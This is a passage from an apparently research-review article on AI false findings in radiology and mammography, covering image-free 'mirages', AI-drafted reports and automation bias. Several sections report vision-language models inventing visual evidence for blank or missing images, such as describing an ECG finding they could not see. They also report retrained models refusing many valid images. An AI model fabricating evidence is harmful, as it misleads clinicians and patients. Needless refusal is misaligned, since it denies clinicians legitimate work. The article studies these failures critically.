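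When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six tests, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. These percentages exaggerate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On one of the tests, which consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, a model that scores 75% with images could guess at random without them and still score about 50%, or two-thirds of its usual accuracy.

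Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On a microscopy test, this cut GPT-5.1's accuracy from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The remaining questions are probably ones where the text suggests a wrong answer, so the 15.4% understates how well the model reads the images.

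Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, ran a similar test with 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors. They chose questions that seemed to require the image, then replaced each image with a blank placeholder. Each model answered every question ten times.

| Model | Correct with the real image | Correct with a blank image | Drop in percentage points |
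|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

GPT-4o scored lowest with blank images, largely because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the better behaviour for a clinical tool, though it counts as a mistake on the exam. The other models mostly chose the right answer from the written case and then described visual evidence for it. GPT-5-mini, for example, correctly diagnosed a heart-rhythm disorder when given a blank ECG and described a slow heartbeat that it could not have seen.

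A small drop in scores doesn't prove that a model ignores images. The case descriptions may have contained enough information to answer most of the questions, even though Felizzi and colleagues picked them for their images. The invented evidence is more worrying than the scores, because a clinician might rely on it when deciding whether to believe the diagnosis.

### Missing-image tests on later models

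Newer models do not always produce fewer mirages. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an internal test using questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. When the questions required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.1 attempted an answer 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 attempted one 88.8% of the time. With looser requirements, the rates were 34.1% and 54%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 was prioritizing the required format over reporting that the chart was missing. A radiology template with a box for every organ might have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

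Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran the closest repeat on 2026 models in *Detect Before You Leap*. They paired each question with four images: the right one, a black one, one from the same field that belonged to another question, and one from a different field. Their published mirage rates include the correct pairings in the total, so even a model that never refuses can't exceed 75%. The table recalculates the rates for three of the 14 models using only the black and wrong images.

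| Model | Plain question | Model also asked to classify the image | With a separate detector as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% | 9% |

The first column probably makes the models look worse than they are. Miah and colleagues looked only for signs of uncertainty in those answers, and a third of the unsuitable images came from the right field. A model that receives another patient's chest radiograph and is asked about a fracture may read it correctly and answer "no fracture". That counts as a mirage here, although the model has no information about whose radiograph it is. These rates are therefore not comparable with the 60% that Asadi and colleagues found with no image.

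Even so, asking the model to say whether the image was blank, unrelated or suitable removed most of the errors. This suggests these models can often detect an unsuitable image but don't report it unless asked. The instruction helped weaker models in the same study much less, and it didn't help one of them at all.

### Catching mirages before the clinician sees them

Miah and colleagues built a detector that combines simple checks for blank images, the language model's own classification, and a score from a separate image-recognition model for how well parts of the image match the words of the question. It caught nearly all blank images but did less well on chest radiographs. The matching score alone was no better than chance at telling the right chest radiograph from another patient's. When the researchers left chest radiograph questions out of the detector's training, the full system let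 through about a third of the unsuitable images in that category.

A hospital may need only ordinary software to catch these failures. The software can check that a file has arrived, isn't blank, and has a patient number that matches the request. These checks won't help if the model receives the right image and ignores it.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question with and without the image, and distrust answers that don't change. Asadi and colleagues report that a system built on this idea eliminated mirages in models for heart images without losing accuracy. Normal images may again be a problem, because "normal" can be both the correct reading and the model's default answer.

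Ahmed and colleagues instead retrained ten open models to decline when an image was blank or wrong. Their definition of a mirage was stricter than that of Miah's team and excluded responses that correctly described the wrong image. Retraining reduced the mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 45% to 88% across the models to 3% to 18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones were on wrong images from the same field. People also found responses to these images hard to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images.

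The models also refuse some valid images. Across four training runs, one model refused between 3.5% and 25% of them. If one image in 1,000 were missing, this model would prevent at most about one mirage per 1,000 images while refusing between 35 and 250 valid ones. Clinicians might respond by switching the tool off or resubmitting images until they get an answer.

### Editing drafts that contain planted errors

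Radiologists may encounter a language model's findings in a draft report that AI writes and a clinician then edits and signs. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested whether errors in such drafts remain after editing. One radiologist and two residents each reported on 20 chest CT scans. They started from a simulated AI draft for half of the scans and from a standard template that describes a normal scan for the rest.

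GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original radiologists' reports. In half the cases, Acosta and colleagues had it add one to three errors, such as a false finding or a missing one. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether true or false. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

| | Normal template | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
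| Signed reports | 29 | 30 |
| Median reporting time | 573 s | 435 s |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The readers were 24% faster with drafts (p = 0.003), and the difference in errors was not significant. But the averages work out to only about 11 errors in total with templates and eight with drafts, so by a rough calculation the data are compatible with drafts causing anywhere from 70% fewer errors to 75% more.

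The study can show that drafts save time for some readers on some scans, but its three readers differed too much to estimate how much time radiologists in general would save. One reader's median time fell from 678 to 356 seconds, while another's barely changed, from 904 to 879. The statistical model allowed for some readers being slower than others but not for some benefiting more than others, so the small p-value is weak evidence that another reader would benefit.

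The study also doesn't show how often readers deleted a false finding, because Acosta and colleagues report total errors rather than what happened to each planted one. Only about 15 of the signed reports began as drafts with planted errors. Some planted errors may also have stayed in the signed reports without counting as clinically significant. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant errors in a separate set of CT reports. They intended the errors to be significant, but of the errors that radiologists found, the radiologists rated only 29% as significant.

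Comparing AI drafts with a template is fair because radiologists already use templates, but templates cause errors too. A reader who forgets to change "no nodule" in a template leaves a false negative in the report, while forgetting to delete an invented nodule from a draft leaves a false finding. The number of errors could therefore be equal even if drafts led to less missed disease and more needless follow-up. Four of the researchers, including the senior author, also work for a company that develops radiology AI.

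### Signing drafts without changes

Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues followed five radiologists as they got used to AI-drafted reports on 756 chest radiographs. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* (2025), the share of drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. They accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal radiographs and 52.6% for abnormal ones.

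The rise in acceptance is small. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, the radiologists worked through seven batches. If the batches were equal in size, they accepted about 30 more drafts unedited in the last batch of 540 than in the first. The radiologists may have become less careful, or they may have stopped rewording sentences that were already correct. Hong and colleagues caution that greater comfort with unedited drafts did not necessarily affect diagnostic accuracy. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether the radiologists also left a larger share of false findings in place.

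An earlier study by Hong's group shows how an AI draft can influence several readers at once. In a case shown in Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*, the draft mentioned calcifications from old inflammation. Four of five radiologists then included them in their reports, and only one kept the lung nodule that had appeared in the readings without AI. The draft may have corrected several radiologists, but if it was wrong, it led them all to the same mistake, and a second reader who saw the same draft might well have repeated it.

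The drafts in that study seem to have helped on average. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer, according to the same review.

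More recent studies of routine work also report better average results with AI drafts. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, reports by junior radiologists who edited AI drafts scored 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for reports written without AI. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* describes a 2026 study in which using forms prefilled by AI improved accuracy on bedside chest radiographs. As with the studies of pathologists, though, these averages can hide harm from the AI's false findings.

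The number of false findings to delete from an AI draft depends on the type of scan. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest radiographs in which raters found false-positive findings in 11.3% of evaluations of AI drafts and 9.7% of evaluations of radiologists' reports. CT drafts appear to be much worse. Corbière and colleagues compared 13 CT models with a fixed template that calls every scan normal. Most of the models' drafts contained more significant errors than the template, because the models reported more unsupported findings than correct ones.

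That comparison may be slightly unfair to the models, because Corbière and colleagues counted any abnormality a model reported as an error if it wasn't in the original radiologist's report. So a model that spotted something the radiologist had overlooked would lose points. Still, a radiologist may have more to correct when starting from one of these CT drafts than from the template, and the extra corrections are mostly false findings to delete.

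### Mirages and clinicians

No published experiment seems to have tested how clinicians respond to mirages. Asadi's and Felizzi's teams tested only models, and the drafts in Acosta's study were real reports with errors added. The claim that mirages would mislead clinicians is therefore inferred from how clinicians respond to other false findings. It's also unclear how often images go missing in hospital systems that use language models, so nobody can yet estimate how many patients this affects.

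The inference is partly reasonable. In "Care to Explain?", most physicians who were shown a false report of pneumonia misread the normal radiograph. Mirages also come with fluent, specific descriptions, and AuntMinnie reported that persuasive reasons made the readers in Song's study more likely to accept wrong diagnoses.

However, mirages may be easier to reject than the false findings in those experiments. A researcher or an image-reading system usually puts a false mark on something that could pass for disease. A mirage has no connection to the patient's scan, so it may describe a large stroke in a brain that plainly has none, or omit an obvious pacemaker. A radiologist who notices one such mismatch has reason to distrust the whole draft.

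The mirages that radiologists are most likely to accept are probably mild, common findings, such as a slightly enlarged heart, and findings that match the reason for the scan. If the referring doctor asks about pneumonia, a model with no image may well describe pneumonia. The radiologist is already looking for it and may mistake a faint, harmless shadow for it.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by withholding the image from the model for a random share of drafts and counting how many invented findings radiologists leave in the reports they sign. The other drafts would need to contain true findings, to rule out blanket distrust of the AI as the reason for any rejections.

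## False findings in routine practice

Most experiments so far used test sets enriched with disease, and in many of them researchers planted the AI's errors. In routine work, disease is rarer, the software makes its own mistakes, and a radiologist can ask a colleague. Under conditions close to routine practice, AI still increased some radiologists' false positives on chest radiographs. The largest breast screening studies found no overall increase in false positives.

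### Four commercial systems on ordinary chest radiographs

In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chest Radiography* (2026), Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested commercial AI on consecutive patients, so disease was about as common as in the hospital's normal work. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, five radiologists with one to six years of experience read 1,861 radiographs from 1,200 patients once without AI and once with each of four systems, waiting two weeks between sessions. They looked for five kinds of finding, including lung nodules and pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs).

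None of the systems consistently improved accuracy. For nodules and effusions, several pairings of a radiologist with a system were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because false positives rose. Yet four of the five radiologists felt more confident with AI. Three of them read faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case.

Five radiologists, four systems and five kinds of finding make 100 combinations, and a few would look significantly worse by chance unless the analysis corrected for multiple comparisons. But the harm occurred in two kinds of finding, a pattern that chance would not explain well. The reference standard is a bigger concern. It was the final clinical report, plus CT results where available, so a radiologist who spotted a small effusion with the AI's help would be marked wrong if the original report had missed it. The cause of the extra false positives is also unclear. Some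 radiologists may have accepted the AI's false marks, while others may have become more willing to report disease in general.

Some of the radiologists asked for senior review less often when they used certain AI systems. This saves time but removes a check by the person most likely to recognise a false finding.

The results also depend on which product a hospital buys. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of seven products on radiographs from 5,235 patients, in which sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports that the products gave between 10 and 2,039 false positives beyond those in the radiologists' reports. A radiologist would hardly ever have a false finding to reject with the product that gave the fewest, but might have one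 in roughly two of every five patients with the product that gave the most.

### Which normal mammograms carry a mark

Breast screening offers much larger numbers. Older detection software marked about four in five normal mammograms, but newer programmes show radiologists far fewer marks.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that only mammograms scoring 8 or more could carry the software's marks, because they wanted to avoid disturbing the radiologists and causing false positives. They expected about 30% of mammograms to score that high, but in the first 40,000 women screened with AI, 23% did. Radiologists read each mammogram before switching on the marks, but they could see the overall score from the start, so their first reading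 was not independent of the AI.

The score also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read mammograms that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a different arrangement in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had called the mammogram normal. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining mammograms had no tag or alert. Radiologists therefore saw an alert for only 0.9% of the women screened with AI.

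In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial in which radiologists recalled few of the women flagged only by AI, the first readers did not see the AI's output. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, mammograms that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference, where radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman. A false AI finding could therefore mislead radiologists only at the conference.

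Whether the AI flags a normal mammogram for recall also depends on the cut-off score. For Warren and colleagues' study, the AI developer used 10,000 cases from each of two British screening centres to choose a cut-off for each centre that suited its recall rate. The same normal mammogram could therefore be flagged at one centre and not at the other.

### Recall, false positives and cancers found

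*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives results for all 105,915 women in the MASAI analysis. The table compares them with PRAIM's adjusted results. For PRAIM, the last row is recall minus cancers found.

| Per 1,000 women screened | MASAI, AI | MASAI, no AI | PRAIM, AI | PRAIM, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
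| Cancers found | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalled without cancer | 14.6 | 14.5 | 30.7 | 32.6 |

MASAI is the stronger comparison because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. It recorded 772 false positives with AI and 765 without. The confidence interval runs from 9% fewer false positives with AI to 11% more, which rules out anything like the rise of nearly a third at Fenton's seven facilities after they adopted the older software.

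*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Those rates give a *d′* of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without, so screening with AI distinguished cancers from normal mammograms better and didn't just lower the threshold for recall. Low AI scores also didn't seem to reassure radiologists into missing more cancers. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

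PRAIM is harder to interpret because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms with AI and then switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, recall was 44.5 per 1,000 women with AI and 38.4 without it. Adjusting for the tag and for which radiologists read the mammogram reversed this difference. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but the conclusion that AI didn't raise recall still depends on the adjustment being right. Some of the researchers worked for the software's maker.

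Results from other programmes vary. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled the available studies and found that recall was 5% lower with AI (confidence interval 19% lower to 12% higher). Individual results ranged from 21% lower in an American practice to 13% higher in a Spanish programme. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63% while cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. These three studies compared periods before and after AI was introduced, so other changes may explain some of the differences.

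### What a stable recall rate can hide

In MASAI, the AI was meant to influence radiologists, an aim Hernström and colleagues describe as a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is rare in exams with low scores should make fewer false recalls there, and those who see a high score should miss fewer cancers. If this works, the overall recall rate could change little because the two effects would largely offset each other.

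The interim results, which Lång and colleagues break down by score, show how unevenly the false recalls fell:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Recalled without cancer | Share of women without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 36,815 | 36 | 404 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 208 | 7.8% |
| Highest 1% (included in the row above) | 490 | 136 | 53 | 15.0% |

The software flagged the highest 1% as "extra high risk", and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. Even so, they dismissed 301 of the 354 flags (85%) on women in whom screening found no cancer.

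Radiologists recalled healthy women with an AI score of 10 about seven times as often as healthy women with lower scores. The mammograms that scored 10 probably looked more suspicious anyway, so the useful comparison would be with similar women in the control group. The researchers did not run the software on the control group's mammograms, so this comparison is not possible.

The MASAI researchers planned to store the control group's images so they could run the AI on them later. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group and those with a score of 10 in the AI group. If false recalls at that score were more common in the AI group, the AI output would be the likely cause. The comparison is less clear at lower scores, where one radiologist read each mammogram in the AI group and two did in the control group. Lång and colleagues note that single reading alone leads to fewer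 false positives. MASAI's stable rate of false recalls could therefore reflect fewer from single reading and more from the AI.

An average can also hide differences between radiologists. Suppose two radiologists each read mammograms from 5,000 healthy women, and each recalls 75 of them without AI. With AI, one accepts some false marks and recalls 100, while the other is reassured by low scores and recalls 50. The total is still 150 false recalls, but the AI has changed the outcome for at least 50 women.

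Researchers could use MASAI's records to check whether this happened by comparing each radiologist's decisions with and without AI, because its 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. But each radiologist had only about 50 false recalls in each group, so only large differences would be detectable.

In MASAI, false positives were more common with AI among women aged 60 and over. The totals with and without AI were almost equal, so false positives among younger women must have been about as common with AI or slightly less common. In PRAIM, false recalls (recalls minus cancers) fell with AI from 41.6 to 38.6 per 1,000 among women in their fifties and barely changed among those in their sixties (20.9 and 20.6).

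Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on AI over time. MASAI's false positives show no sign of this. Among women who joined after the interim analysis, the false-positive rate was 1.2% in both groups, calculated by subtracting the interim counts from the final ones. However, the trial recruited for only 20 months, and such reliance could take longer to develop.

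### Alerts that followed a normal reading

PRAIM gives more direct evidence that false alerts change decisions, because the radiologist had already called the mammogram normal when the alert appeared. Radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 mammograms and accepted 1,077. In Germany, a mammogram goes to a consensus conference if either reader finds it suspicious. After these conferences, 541 of the women were recalled, and 204 of them had cancer.

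Excluding those 204 women, radiologists accepted 873 of 2,029 alerts (43%), and 337 women (17%) had a false recall. In Nishikawa's experiment with older software, the share of false recalls was about 6%.

However, it was reasonable for radiologists to take PRAIM's alerts seriously. At least 9% of the alerts pointed to a cancer that the radiologist had just passed as normal, compared with about one in 2,250 marks in Freer and Ulissey's clinic. Radiologists who accepted an alert also only had to discuss the case with colleagues, who then cleared about half of the women.

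The alerts may not have caused all 337 false recalls. In some cases, the other radiologist may have found the mammogram suspicious anyway. Radiologists may also have read less carefully the first time because they expected an alert if they overlooked something.

If the alerts did cause all of them, they added about 1.3 false recalls per 1,000 women. Yet the adjusted rate of false recalls was 1.9 per 1,000 lower with AI than without, so something else must then have prevented about three per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tags "may exploit automation bias" by making radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman. In that case, PRAIM's slightly lower recall rate would be the net result of alerts sending some women for needless tests and tags sparing others.

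The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag may have reassured them, but the tagged mammograms could also have been easier to read. The unadjusted recall rate for women with tagged mammograms was 1.2% in the AI group and 1.1% in the control group, which shows no sign of reassurance. But the two groups had different mixes of radiologists, so this comparison is inconclusive.

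### The cost of rejecting false alerts

Radiologists spend time on false alerts even when they reject them. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial system on chest radiographs from 1,506 patients at a German hospital to look for nodules, fractures, pneumonia and pleural effusions. The AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as the radiologists (1,116 compared with 671).

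The radiologists who wrote the original reports had no AI, although Kromrey and colleagues describe their diagnoses as "augmented by AI". Two chest specialists later reviewed only the cases where the AI disagreed with the report, knowing what the AI had found. The ratio therefore doesn't show how radiologists behave when they use the system in routine work. As in Browning's study of prostate biopsies, any false finding the specialists accepted would have counted as correct.

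For nodules, fractures and pneumonia, the final diagnosis was negative for 618 of about 940 AI findings. Roughly two-thirds of the findings were therefore rejected, or about 41 per 100 patients. The AI wrongly marked nipple shadows and catheters as nodules, and the surfaces of the shoulder joint as fracture lines. Radiologists can dismiss many of these errors quickly, but a radiologist using this system would have to do so throughout the day.

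PRAIM's alerts took longer to deal with but were much rarer. The median reading time was 99 seconds for mammograms with an alert, 69 seconds more than for those with neither a tag nor an alert. If each of the 2,233 alerts took an extra 69 seconds, the total would be about 43 hours for 260,739 women, or 0.6 seconds per woman. By contrast, Schwartz and colleagues' estimate for the older software implies about 15 extra seconds for a two-minute reading with the average 2.8 marks. These rough figures leave out the time several radiologists spent discussing accepted alerts in consensus conferences.

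Alerts for brain haemorrhage on CT seem to be a heavier burden. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 American radiologists who read scans remotely and had access to a commercial system. Only 18.5% agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 10.8% said the AI reduced their reading time. About a third (33.8%) agreed that the extra time spent reviewing false alerts outweighed the benefits. This question was worded as if false alerts take extra time, and the survey didn't measure how much time they take.

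Specialists in brain imaging were more likely than other radiologists to say the extra time was not worthwhile (52.2% compared with 23.8%). They may gain less from the alerts because they miss fewer haemorrhages on their own. Some respondents wrote that the system mostly found obvious haemorrhages.

Only two of the 65 radiologists in Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. The others may still accept some false alerts, since 30.8% of respondents said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions, and 32.3% felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI. Some also described extra consultations because of false alerts, so a false finding that the radiologist doubts can also take up a colleague's time.

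## What the studies have in common and where they differ

False AI findings made readers more suspicious of healthy patients in the Brown and Munich experiments, but British screening readers recalled fewer healthy women when they saw false marks. A Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), helps to explain the difference. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a system from the company that supplied the British study.

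| Study | Task | Readers | AI | Evidence that normal images were normal | Wrong advice | False positives, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False findings on no-finding images* | | | | | | |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Request a CT after a chest radiograph | 5 radiologists | Simulated | CT within two weeks | 12 of 90 images | 51%, 81–86% |
| Kim and colleagues | Find brain aneurysms | 3 residents, 3 radiologists, 3 neuroradiologists | Real | Two senior neuroradiologists | 10 of 20 scans | Residents 37%, 77%; radiologists 40%, 53%; neuroradiologists 37%, 37% |
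| Taib and colleagues | Recall after a mammogram | 10 screening readers | Real | Three years of follow-up | 28 of 60 cases | 79%, 61% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Recall after a mammogram | 3 radiologists | Real | Two years of follow-up | 133 of 758 cases | 33%, 14% |
| *Wrong grades or estimates* | | | | | | |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Assign a BI-RADS category | 27 radiologists | Simulated | – | 12 of 40 mammograms | Not measured |
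| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimate the share of tumour cells | 28, mostly pathologists | Real | – | Much less accurate on about half of the images | Not measured |

The percentages in the last column measure different things. For the aneurysm scans, they count any rating above "certainly not present", while the other studies count decisions to order a scan or recall a woman. The Swedish figures cover all the healthy women, and the others cover only images with a false finding.

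The two studies of grades and estimates can't show how often a reader would accept a false finding of disease on a normal image. "Care to Explain?" included a false finding of pneumonia on a normal radiograph, but it isn't in the table because it used only one such image and had no readings without AI.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

Readers struggled with the normal images even without AI, so difficulty alone can't explain the disagreement between the studies. It did limit how much false AI marks could lower the British readers' accuracy, since those readers had made few correct decisions to begin with. Their improvement is unlikely to reflect bad luck in the first round, because the researchers chose the cases based on the AI's mistakes rather than the readers'.

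The order of the sessions doesn't explain the disagreement either. The Brown, British and Swedish readers all worked without AI first, yet false positives rose among the Brown readers and fell among the other two groups. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested order directly. In that study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease on chest radiographs, with and without an AI's predictions. Order had no detectable effect on accuracy, though the radiologists got faster with practice. When some of them saw the same patients again at least two weeks later, the AI predictions from earlier sessions no longer influenced their estimates.

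Experience is a better-supported explanation. Beginners were the most easily misled in both the Munich and Dratsch experiments, but the evidence is weaker for qualified radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed data on 140 radiologists from the same project as Agarwal's. Radiologists with more than six years of experience benefited from AI about as much as the others, and being a chest specialist or having used AI before made no reliable difference. However, these comparisons average over the AI's right and wrong predictions. A radiologist who follows the AI closely gains more when it is right and loses more when it is wrong, and could end up with the same average as one who ignores it.

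Trust built beforehand may matter, but none of the experiments in the table varied it. The share of wrong advice may not explain the different results. It was only 13% in the Brown experiment and about half in the British one, but the Swedish AI was wrong in only 18% of cases and false positives still fell by more than half.

The display probably explains more of the difference. A false "abnormal" label gives a reader only a reason for suspicion. The British and Swedish readers also saw scores from 0 to 100, and a low score can reassure someone who is already worried. In the Swedish study, the number of healthy women recalled fell from 124 to 53. The AI scored only 15 healthy women at or above its cut-off of 40, so women below the cut-off must account for at least 56 of the 71 fewer recalls. Most of the improvement therefore came from low scores or missing marks, not from readers rejecting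 high-scoring false findings.

The effect of a score may also depend on what the reader already thinks. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI predictions below 20% made radiologists' estimates more accurate on average. Predictions between 20% and 60% raised the estimates, and uncertain predictions in general made the estimates less accurate. A score of 35, as in AuntMinnie's example from the British study, might therefore worry a radiologist who had seen nothing suspicious but reassure one who was about to recall the woman. That explanation would fit both sets of results, but these studies didn't show clinicians different scores for the same image.

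The consequences of a false call can't explain the disagreement, because in these experiments the readers' decisions didn't affect any patients. There is also little evidence that the stakes changed how readers used AI. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to win $120 for accurate estimates, which made no significant difference. But the bonus penalised errors in both directions, whereas fear of a lawsuit mainly discourages radiologists from dismissing a finding. The small effect of keeping the AI result on file in the Brown experiment is more relevant but less certain.

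### How common the disease is

The Swedish mammograms came from routine screening, so Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could compare the test results with the original decisions:

| | Routine screening | Test without AI | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 6 (2%) | 124 (33%) | 53 (14%) |
| Women with cancer recalled, of 379 | 232 (61%) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |

The study radiologists recalled about 20 times as many healthy women as the original readers had. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the test and became more willing to recall women. They say the radiologists didn't know the proportion of cancers, although two of the three also co-wrote the study.

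A lower threshold explains only part of the difference. The calculated *d′* was 2.4 for routine screening and 1.3 for the test without AI, and a change in threshold alone would not have changed *d′*. The test also used different radiologists, who lacked the earlier mammograms and medical history that radiologists normally use. With AI, *d′* rose to about 1.8, so the AI made the radiologists better at distinguishing cancer from non-cancer as well as more reluctant to recall.

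The high share of cancers in these tests probably exaggerates how many false recalls AI can prevent. The Swedish test led readers to recall a third of the healthy women, so an AI calibrated for ordinary screening had many needless recalls to prevent. Radiologists who recall only 2% of healthy women leave AI far fewer to prevent. The British result may be exaggerated for the same reason, since two-thirds of its cases were cancers.

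Prevalence also determines what an effect measured in an experiment would mean for a screening programme. The false labels in the Brown experiment raised false positives by about 30 percentage points. An effect of between 3 and 4 points per marked mammogram would account for the whole fall in specificity at Fenton's seven facilities. The harm formula gives these numbers of extra false recalls per 10,000 women screened, of whom 9,940 don't have cancer:

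| Normal mammograms with a false alert | 3-point effect | 30-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, as in PRAIM | 2 | 24 |
| 10%, as in the earlier example | 30 | 298 |
| 83%, as with older detection software | 248 | 2,475 |

If 10% of normal mammograms had false alerts and each alert raised the chance of recall by 3 percentage points, the 149 false recalls expected at MASAI's rate would rise by a fifth. A 30-point effect would triple them. An effect that large is implausible for the older software, because clinics would have noticed the rise immediately. In PRAIM, the effect was at most 17 points, since only 17% of the false alerts ended in a false recall. A programme can therefore limit the harm by showing fewer false alerts, even if each one is quite persuasive.

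### Who decides that an image is normal

Whether a finding counts as false depends on the reference standard, so changing the standard can change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis on 50 knee radiographs, with and without AI. The radiographs and their labels came from the same public collection as the AI's training labels. The researchers selected the images so that the AI would be right on 70% of them. According to the public labels, AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002).

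A radiologist and two residents then graded the same 50 images without seeing the labels. They judged 23 to be indeterminate, meaning neither clearly normal nor clearly diseased. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.18). The AI may still have helped a little, because there was a small but significant benefit when comparing each student's answers immediately before and after they saw its output (p = 0.046).

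The benefit shrank mainly because the 23 indeterminate images were left out, not because labels were corrected. On the remaining 27 images, the improvement was small and non-significant even when scored against the public labels. Most of the original benefit had come from the indeterminate images, where the AI moved students towards the labels of the collection it was trained on. Agreement with those labels counted as accuracy, even though the panel couldn't say whether they were right.

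In the public dataset, 25 knees were labeled free of osteoarthritis, but the panel agreed on only six. They judged 14 to be indeterminate and five to be diseased. The AI had made seven false positives according to the public labels, but the panel didn't consider any of those seven knees normal, so a student who accepted one of these findings may well have been right.

The panel may also be wrong. Before discussing the images, its members agreed on the exact grade only slightly better than chance, and they tended to give higher grades than the public labels. Early osteoarthritis is also a matter of degree, which makes the correct grade uncertain. This should be less of a problem where researchers can check for cancer with CT or years of follow-up, as in the Brown and British experiments. It is a bigger concern for subjective diagnoses such as mild dysplasia of the larynx.

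### Accepting false findings or missing disease

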